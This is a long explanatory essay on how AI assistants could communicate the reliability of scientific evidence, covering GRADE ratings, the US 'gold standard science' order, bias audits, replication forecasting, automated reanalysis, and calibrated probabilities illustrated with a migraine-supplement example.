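A grade can become exaggerated in the same way. Raters may have moderate certainty that the patented drug prevents at least 10 emergency visits per 1,000 people in a year. An assistant shortens this to "good evidence", a user takes that to mean the drug is good, and the company advertises it as "top-rated by AI". But the raters didn't consider the drug's price or compare the drug with the supplement.

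### The "gold standard science" order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), that made a label for good science part of US government policy. Its nine tenets require gold standard science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own findings, falsifiable, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

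In medicine "gold standard" usually refers to randomised trials, but the order doesn't rank study designs. It requires government employees to weigh evidence by its quality and relevance, with design as one consideration among several. GRADE gives raters a procedure for reaching their label, whereas the order mostly lists qualities that research should have. It has no levels, weights or rule for research that meets six tenets and fails three.

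The order gives political staff the final say. Each agency head must name a senior appointee to oversee how the agency evaluates alleged violations, and this process is the "sole and exclusive" way of handling them unless the law requires otherwise. The appointee may, but doesn't have to, consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process. Agencies must also review their actions from January 2021 to January 2025, the years of the Biden administration, but the order requires no similar review of any other period.

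Trump justified the order partly by the replication crisis, stating that most researchers believe science faces one. That fairly summarizes a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 researchers, in which 52% saw a significant crisis and 38% a slight one, although the respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire on the subject. The order's three main examples of misused science concern a teachers' union's edits to guidance on reopening schools, a worst-case projection for right whales, and an unlikely scenario for coal use in climate models. None of them involves a failed replication. Low replication rates are a reason for caution about published findings in general, but they don't show which findings an appointee should reject.

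The order also states that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, responded in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the story is more complicated. In Pew Research Center surveys, confidence fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later.

The text of the order gives its defenders a reasonable case. It requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, state their uncertainties, and protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views. A federal appeals court had already overturned the whale opinion because the agency had sought out the worst case. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, published by the free-market think tank CEI, Marlo Lewis calls the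 order a "sea-change in national policy". Curry (2026), in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, quotes a later administration paper accusing scientists of using autonomy "as a shield against accountability". Curry criticizes the paper but accepts that governments have some legitimate interest in how public research is run.

Critics object mainly to who applies the tenets. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump’s “gold standard science” order gives politics control over public health*, David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued in *Science* that the order lets appointees override agency scientists. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) report in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* that the government's main climate science site, climate.gov, began redirecting visitors in June 2025 with a banner that cited the order. Officials never explained which tenet the site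 had violated.

Two of their other examples suggest that officials apply the standard unevenly. Since November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has told readers that "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based claim, because studies haven't ruled out every possibility. No study could rule out every possibility. In a Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, the rate of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was 0.93 times the rate without it, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was a 2% increase.

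The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited gold standard science when it proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. Gehrke and Pacenza report that chemical industry consultants carried out the newer, more reassuring studies with industry money. The funding doesn't prove those studies wrong, but the ninth tenet of gold standard science is freedom from conflicts of interest. An official who demanded near-certainty about vaccines would need a good reason to demand less certainty about the gas.

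Routine implementation has been milder than either side's rhetoric. Daniel (2025) found that agencies' first plans mostly continued or expanded long-standing policies. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) credits the agency's plan for assessing fluoride with meeting all nine tenets, including acceptance of negative results, even though the agency has not yet assessed the results. The EPA is still developing metrics to find out whether its implementation works.

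The order was in force in early December 2026, but a plan to tie grant funding to the label was on hold. In May the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, proposed new rules for grants. E&E News' *Trump targets science in OMB's grants revamp* reports that institutions meeting gold standard science metrics would get priority and that political appointees would review every discretionary grant. An OMB spokesperson said the goal was transparency, efficiency and responsible stewardship of public money. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the proposal doesn't define the standard in any more detail.

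Congress blocked the rule until 11 December in a stopgap law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The National Science Foundation had planned to align its own grantmaking with the rule anyway but dropped that plan for now, van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. In AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), biologists were asking Congress to extend the block.

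### One label for millions of people

A model that labels evidence for many millions of people can mislead all of them about the same finding, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a biased doctor, who misleads only her own patients.

Suppose independent advisers each misjudge 10% of findings as sound or unsound, and a model misjudges only 5%. The model is more reliable than any single adviser, but someone who asks three advisers and follows the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The advisers will also disagree 27% of the time, which gives her a reason to look more closely. Asking the same model three times gives little of this protection. Switching to another company's assistant may not help much either, since many models favour the same sources.

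An assistant's errors can also reinforce themselves. If websites copy a wrong label, it will appear in later models' training text and search results, where it will look like independent confirmation.

A widely used label also gives institutions a reason to earn it. That could be useful if the criteria reward registering trials in advance or sharing data, but it could also distort research. If any large randomised trial earned an "A", a drug company could test its product against a placebo rather than a cheaper treatment, even though many patients need to know how the two treatments compare. A small hospital with a promising but unprofitable idea might not be able to afford the trial needed for an "A". The proposed US grant rule would add similar pressure by tying funding to a label whose meaning the government hasn't settled.

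### Whose testimony counts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" to describe a listener believing someone less because of prejudice about who they are. Some critics fear that evidence rankings make such disbelief official. The only clear place on the evidence pyramid for a patient's account of her own illness is near the bottom, beside case reports. Mercuri and colleagues ask whose confidence a GRADE rating describes, since patients and doctors may start from different knowledge and values. Lee cites concerns that automated tools will make standards of evidence more uniform and disproportionately harm scientists from historically marginalised groups.

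Ranking evidence by study design affects groups unequally, even though in principle it treats a patient's claim about cause and effect no worse than a famous professor's. Groups that researchers rarely recruit into trials have little evidence except testimony, so the ranking leaves more of what they know out of the answer.

In chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME, a formal ranking of evidence worked first against patients and then for them. In 2011 PACE, a British randomised trial of 641 people, reported that gradually increasing exercise helped. Many patients said that exercise had made them worse, but supporters of the therapy could cite a large trial in reply. In 2016 a patient, Alem Matthees, obtained the trial's data through freedom-of-information law. When critics applied the original protocol's definition of recovery, the recovery rate after graded exercise fell from 22% to 4%.

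In 2021 NICE, England's guideline body, advised against such programmes. Its raters had used GRADE and judged the evidence low or very low, partly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms. NICE had published its reasons, so researchers who support the therapy were able to publish detailed objections to those ratings.

The weight that testimony deserves depends on the question. A patient knows best how bad her nausea is and whether avoiding an emergency visit would be worth the nausea, but she is less able to tell whether a supplement caused it. Still, if many people who have never met report the same unexpected harm, researchers have good reason to investigate it, even when no trial has measured it.

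### The case for writing the criteria down

Defenders of formal grading can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that informal judgement is worse. A person who weighs studies informally reads the same distorted literature, with the same unpublished trials missing. He also has his own loyalties and prejudices, and no written rule that others could use to check them. The same is true of an assistant that has no grading scheme but still favours some sources. If a professor dismisses a patient's complaint, the patient can't tell whether he doubts her or the type of evidence. When raters give reasons, an outsider can compare two decisions and ask why they lowered one drug's grade for industry funding but not another's.

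Written requirements have exposed bias before. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because companies had to register them with a regulator. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease treatments that a US government institute had funded. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their plans in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things also changed over those years, including ordinary medical care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But it probably left researchers much less free to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the data.

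The US order partly supports this reply. Officials used a formal-sounding label for an informal judgement about climate.gov. They never wrote down how the site failed the standard, so critics can't check whether it did.

The reply has limits, because public criteria can still favour some findings over others. Core GRADE lets raters move non-randomised evidence up from low certainty if it shows a large effect or a dose-response gradient, but a finding of no effect will normally show neither. A rater following these rules would apparently have to leave the Danish vaccine study at low certainty, however large it was, though outsiders could at least identify the rule responsible. An assistant that showed only "low" would make the CDC's wording look more reasonable than it is.

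Finding a bias doesn't correct it. Lee draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that a scientific community needs public places for criticism, members who respond to it, shared standards, and a diversity of perspectives. A published grading scheme supplies shared standards, but it doesn't make an AI company respond to a patient group that has found a mistake, and a bare letter grade gives the group little to criticise.

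### Testing for each kind of bias

An auditor can test an assistant's grading for bias by giving it the same trial report twice, changing only the name of the university or funder. That name ought not to matter, so bias should show up as a difference between the two grades.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran a test like this on 269 US doctors in 2012, using invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor was willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the report named a company as the funder instead of the National Institutes of Health. The drop was similar for rigorous and sloppy trials. Some extra skepticism of company-funded trials makes sense given what Lundh and colleagues found, so designers should decide beforehand how much the funder ought to matter, write that down, and test whether the model departs from it.

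An auditor can also test for bias by changing a paper's finding while keeping its methods the same. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues did this with journal reviewers in 2010, sending some a paper that reported a benefit and others a nearly identical paper that reported no difference. Reviewers gave the positive version's methods a higher score (8.2 against 7.5 out of 10), although the methods sections were the same. Both versions contained planted errors, and reviewers found about half as many in the positive one.

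The overall rating can reasonably change when a study's result is reversed, because a flaw such as lack of blinding can matter more for one result than for its opposite. But the model's answer to a factual question, such as whether the researchers used random numbers, should never depend on the result.

Auditors also have to allow for models that answer identical prompts differently. Suppose an auditor swaps the funder's name in 200 reports and 40 ratings change. That might be ordinary variation, which she can measure by submitting some reports twice without changes. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 30 of the 40 ratings are lower with the company's name and 10 are higher, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 audits. She should use reports that the model hasn't seen in training, because it might recognise a famous trial whichever funder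 is named.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the source or funder, keep the text | Grading that favours or penalises an institution | Trials that the institution never published |
| Reverse the finding, keep the methods | Grading that favours a conclusion | A rule that is too harsh on a whole type of study |
| Compare published trials with registers and regulators' files | Missing trials and changed outcomes | Treatments that nobody paid to test |
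| Compare patients' priorities with registered trials | Neglected questions | What the missing trials would have found |

Outsiders can run the two swap tests on any assistant that accepts documents, without the company's help. If the ratings barely change but the register shows that half the drug's trials were never published, retraining the model to ignore names won't help. The assistant would have to tell the user that those trials are missing.

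## What could an assistant do besides assigning a grade?

An assistant that drops formal grades still has to tell users how much to trust what it found. It could explain the weaknesses of the evidence in words, forecast whether a finding would hold up in a new study, re-run the analysis, or state a probability. A designer can combine these options, but each has different requirements.

| Option | What the assistant needs | What the user gets |
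|---|---|---|
| Give reasons without a grade | The studies and an appraisal of them | A few sentences on what weakens the evidence |
| Forecast replication | The claim, its statistics and a record of past replications | The chance that a new study would agree |
| Re-run the analysis | The original data | A check of the published numbers |
| State a probability | A claim precise enough to turn out true or false | The chance that it is true, with the main evidence on each side |

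### Reasons without a letter

The five trials of the migraine supplement got a low rating because they were small and everyone knew who was taking it. An assistant could give those reasons instead of the rating. It would still have to appraise the trials, but it wouldn't have to add up flaws that have little in common, as raters do. It could also say that the lack of blinding probably made the supplement look better than it is, which readers can't tell from a low rating.

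Users can't compare such answers at a glance, though. An assistant that chooses its own caveats may also pick the ones that suit its conclusion. It would reduce that risk by working through GRADE's list of reasons every time, even if it never showed the rating.

An assistant that drops the label also has to replace it with something. In two experiments published in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of covid-19. People told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective than people told nothing about quality. Labelling the evidence "high" made no clear difference. People apparently assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so leaving out a low rating without giving the reasons for it would make users overconfident. The effects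 were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the experiments tested only bare labels, so they don't show how people respond to explanations.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services use the Admiralty code, which rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information, two things a single grade can blur. A letter from A to E rates the source, and F means that nobody can judge its reliability. A number from 1 to 5 rates the information, from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable", and 6 means that nobody can judge its credibility. A report marked B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe the code as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s.

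The code could help an assistant that trusts famous names too much. Suppose an unknown student notices copied patient records in a trial's data, and other people open the file and see them too. The student would rate F as a source, but the claim would rate 1. A professor's confident claim that conflicts with everything else might rate B5.

Analysts have trouble rating the source and the information separately, although the code tells them to. Studies going back to the 1960s have found that they seldom give one a high rating and the other a low one. They seem to use the source's reliability as a clue to whether the information is true.

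A reader may count the same evidence twice if a claim's credibility rating already reflects its source. Suppose a claim starts with a 25% chance of being true, a reliable source triples the odds, and independent support triples them again. The odds go from 1:3 to 3:1, a 75% chance. But if the rater judged the claim credible only because of who made it, the odds should triple just once, to 1:1, a 50% chance.

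Language models would probably make the same mistake, since a source's name can change how they judge the same content. A designer could have the model rate the claim with the source hidden and rate the source separately. Even then, the code would suit scientific evidence poorly because it has no place for sample size or blinding, and "confirmed by other sources" could describe 20 web pages that copied one press release.

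### Can people predict what will replicate?

Someone who asks whether a finding is reliable may want to know whether another team would get the same result. People can predict this fairly well. In SCORE, where about half of the papers tested replicated, two projects collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. Participants in repliCATS discussed each claim in groups before estimating the chance that it would replicate. Participants in Replication Markets answered surveys and traded contracts tied to the outcome, and the organisers treated the market price as a probability.

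The Center for Open Science's figures of 76% and 78% are the best accuracies the two projects achieved. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) gives median accuracies of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The forecasts were checked against only 37 replications, so the 73% has an interval from about 57% to 85%.

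Both projects also had a median score of 0.76 on the concordance index, where guessing scores 0.5. GRADE scored only 0.56 to 0.58 in Gartlehner and colleagues' stability test. But that test used pooled medical results, so the gap doesn't prove forecasters would beat GRADE in medicine.

Predicting whether research will replicate may not take much experience. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025) found that beginners and more experienced participants both did somewhat better than chance on hurried research from the covid-19 pandemic, with no significant difference between them.

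### Can machines?

SCORE's three automated systems did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that they designed the systems to predict what human experts would think of a claim. The spread of the systems' scores matched the experts' modestly well, but the scores didn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed. An assistant trained on experts' opinions could fail in the same way, by sounding suitably cautious overall without identifying the claims that call for caution.

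Adding people to an automated system has helped only a little. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether 30 SCORE claims would replicate. Programs trained on 402 earlier replications traded contracts alongside researchers. Without people, the programs predicted that all 30 claims would replicate and were correct on 17. The mixed markets were correct on 16, but their prices, which serve as probability estimates, were closer to the outcomes in four of the six fields.

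A public contest gives a better idea of what newer methods can do. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use language models or any other automated method to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. They received the text of the claim, details of the article and some key statistics.

The organisers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

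| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% against 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

Scores improved a lot after round 1, when teams had the first round's results to learn from. But the table counts only each team's best set of forecasts, which makes all the teams look better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* also sets a harder target, which is for models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone treats automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research.

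Round 3 used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE's claims, and the most confident forecasts came true much less often than their stated confidence implied. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams had learned to expect the higher success rates of the earlier rounds. The round had only 41 claims, so some of the decline could be chance. Still, an assistant would face the same problem whenever a user asked about an unfamiliar field.

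Small tests can make automated forecasts look better than they are. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 studies, 9 of which had replicated. The models played the participants, and the researchers checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. If that score measured how well the model identified successful replications, a program that always predicted success would have scored 78%.

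### Predicting results before they exist

An assistant could also forecast what a study should find, then compare the forecast with the published result. A large mismatch would be a reason to examine the study more closely, though not proof that it was wrong. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast by having GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies still unpublished when its training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Published effects also tend to be too large, so a forecast might match a published result because both were exaggerated.

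Newer models predict effect sizes well, at least in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans for studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' knowledge cut-offs. GPT-6 Astra's median error across 862 forecasts from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers would have missed by 0.082, or 1.2 points. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from most effects being small.

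The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75–83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

In the natural sciences, models were poor at judging which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14–26% right, and human experts got about 20%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome was predictable, and only about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict it without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

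The newest models in Vivalt's study are more capable than those in SciPredict, but the tasks also differ. Giving a sensible range for the effect of a social programme is easier than naming the outcome of a particular chemical experiment. A designer can't assume that an assistant with well-judged confidence in one field will have it in another. Neither study focused on trials of medical treatments.

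### Re-running the analysis

If the data are available, an assistant can reanalyse them to check the published numbers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a dataset and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own statistical code five times per study and produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. For 82 studies, the researchers could compare the model's results with those of people who had reanalysed the same data.

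| Who re-analysed the studies | Same conclusion as the paper | Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | Effect within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, all 169 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, the 82 with human re-analyses | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| People, the same 82 | 83% | 28% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 gave similar results. The table doesn't show that the model is better than people. The human analysts could choose any defensible method, while the model was told to test the paper's claim, so it may have stayed closer to the original analysis. In the full set, the model used a replication's data when the original data were unavailable. When its answer differed from the paper in those cases, the original finding may have been wrong.

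Showing the model more of the paper also made little difference. Its estimates fell within 0.05 of the original for 24% of studies when it had the whole paper and 22% when it had only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model picks a plausible analysis based on the claim and the dataset, and that further detail hardly changes its choice. If so, this approach tests whether a reasonable analysis supports the claim, but not whether the researchers did what they described.

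A mismatch can easily be a false alarm. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced in full. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code or results. The best agent, built on GPT-5.4, got the direction of 91% of the coefficients right, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. Over 80% of its estimates fell within the original margin of error.

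When Kohler and colleagues averaged the grades for all the numbers in each paper, no agent earned a B (an error of up to 20%) or better on more than 63% of papers. An assistant that flagged every paper below a B would have flagged more than a third of them, even though all the papers were reproducible.

Many of the mismatches came from vague papers. In one, the data used the code 200 for Democrats, but the paper didn't say so, and an agent that assumed 100 got the wrong answer. When two of the agents repeated their analyses, 25–32% of the paired estimates also differed between runs by more than the original margin of error. A designer should therefore run the analysis several times and report a mismatch as something to investigate, not as an error by the researchers.

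So far, agents are much closer to automating reproduction than replication, because finding new data is harder for them than analysing it. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims that people had tried to replicate, about half of them successfully. Given the new data and the replicators' code, an agent built on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the replicators 77% of the time. When it had to search the web for suitable data, it found at least one of the right sources for 63% of the claims tested and all of them for 16%.

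### What re-analysis can't detect

An assistant that reruns the analysis on carefully forged data will get the published result. Inspecting the records can expose crude fraud, such as the copied patients in the Elgazzar ivermectin trial, but an assistant that only repeats the main calculation could miss it. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the trial asked a good question. The rosiglitazone trial RECORD counted every cardiovascular admission together, so an exact reproduction of its main result would still have hidden much of any increase in heart attacks. Re-analysis also usually wouldn't correct for confounding, poor blinding or trials that a company never published.

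Automated checks may also change how researchers behave. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that researchers could tailor their papers to pass, or use the same tools to try many analyses and report the one they like.

The most common obstacle is missing data. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers SCORE's researchers assessed, and medical researchers must also protect patients' privacy. For the migraine supplement, an assistant would probably have only the published counts. It could still recalculate the relative risk, check whether any trial had been retracted, and compare the reported outcomes with those in the trial registers.

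### Giving a probability

An assistant can combine these kinds of information into a probability that a user can act on. She can compare a figure such as 55% with the chance of success that would make a treatment worth its risks, which she can't do with GRADE's "low".

The probability has to refer to a claim that could turn out true or false. "The supplement works" is too vague. "A large blinded trial would find at least 10 fewer emergency visits per 1,000 people a year" is much better, because somebody may run that trial. An auditor can then collect hundreds of such forecasts and calculate a Brier score as the results come in.

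To score well, an assistant must be calibrated and must also separate likely claims from unlikely ones. A calibrated assistant's 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an assistant that answered "50%" to every question would be calibrated if half the claims were true. Suppose four assistants each assess 100 claims, of which 50 are true. The last three sort the claims equally well, with 40 true claims in the half they rate likely and 10 in the other half.

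| What the assistant says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.18 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.20 |

The second assistant scores best because it states its confidence accurately. The other two know just as much but score worse because they are overconfident. An assistant can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or hedging, so the score is a fair test of honesty about uncertainty.

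Scoring an assistant's forecasts of trial results has practical limits. Large trials take years, and researchers never run most of the trials that would settle users' questions. The trials they do run may be unusual, so a good record on them might not carry over to other questions. A new trial can also share the old ones' flaws, in which case the assistant would earn a good score for predicting a wrong answer. An auditor also needs many forecasts to judge calibration, because even if an assistant's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, between about 34 and 45 out of 50 could come true by chance.

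Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues examined how people in 24 countries interpreted the probability terms in the United Nations climate panel's reports. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the error. Readers may also take GRADE's "likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended.

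### What developers want from their assistants

Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it wants the model's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when these conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also wants the model to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

An assistant that followed this guidance could tell a parent that large studies have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, regardless of what the CDC's website says. But an assistant can be confidently wrong when it disagrees with an official body, and official bodies are often right. A record of which was right each time they disagreed would show whether users should want an assistant to disagree with official bodies.

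OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 description of how its models should behave, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If "confident" means 95%, "hedged" means 60% and no answer counts as 50%, the scores are 0.0025, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.90. The Brier score also measures how much worse each answer is than the one before. Making a hedged answer confident improves the score by about 0.16 if the answer is right and worsens it by about 0.54 if it is wrong.

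### One question, three answers

Suppose the user with migraine asks whether the supplement would help her avoid the emergency department. The assistant has only the five trials.

To give a probability, the assistant needs a starting point. Suppose it judges that 30% of supplements with this much early promise would show a benefit of at least 10 per 1,000 in a large blinded trial, and that the five trials' results are three times as probable if this supplement is one of them as if it isn't. The odds are then (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 3, or about 1.3 to 1, a probability of about 55%. Both judgements are illustrative, and the first matters a lot, because starting from 15% would give about 35%.

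| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Grade | "Low certainty: the supplement may reduce emergency visits for migraine." |
| Reasons | "In five trials with 1,200 people, 6% of those who took the supplement needed emergency care for migraine within a year, compared with 10% of those who didn't. The real benefit may be smaller, because the trials were small and everyone knew who was taking it. They can't rule out rare liver damage." |
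| Probability | "There is about a 55% chance that a large blinded trial would find at least 10 fewer emergency visits per 1,000 people a year. Visits were 40% lower in five trials, but nobody was blinded, and most supplements this promising don't hold up." |

She learns from the grade that the evidence is weak, but not how large the benefit might be or what is wrong with the trials. She may take "low" to mean that the supplement hardly works.

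From the reasons, she learns that about 4 people in 100 avoided an emergency visit, and that the true figure is probably lower. She can also disagree. If she goes to hospital only when she can't stop vomiting, she may doubt that knowing about a pill would change her decision. But she has to work out for herself how much the flaws matter, which is hard for someone who has never appraised a trial.

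She can use the probability to decide. 55% is high enough for adding a cheap supplement to her usual drug, but far too low for giving up a drug that works. She also needs the second sentence to tell whether the estimate is considered or a guess, and to see that the answer depends on a pessimistic view of supplements in general.

None of the three answers includes who paid for the trials or whether other trials went unpublished. The assistant could add a sentence about this to the second or third answer, but a grade alone can't convey it.
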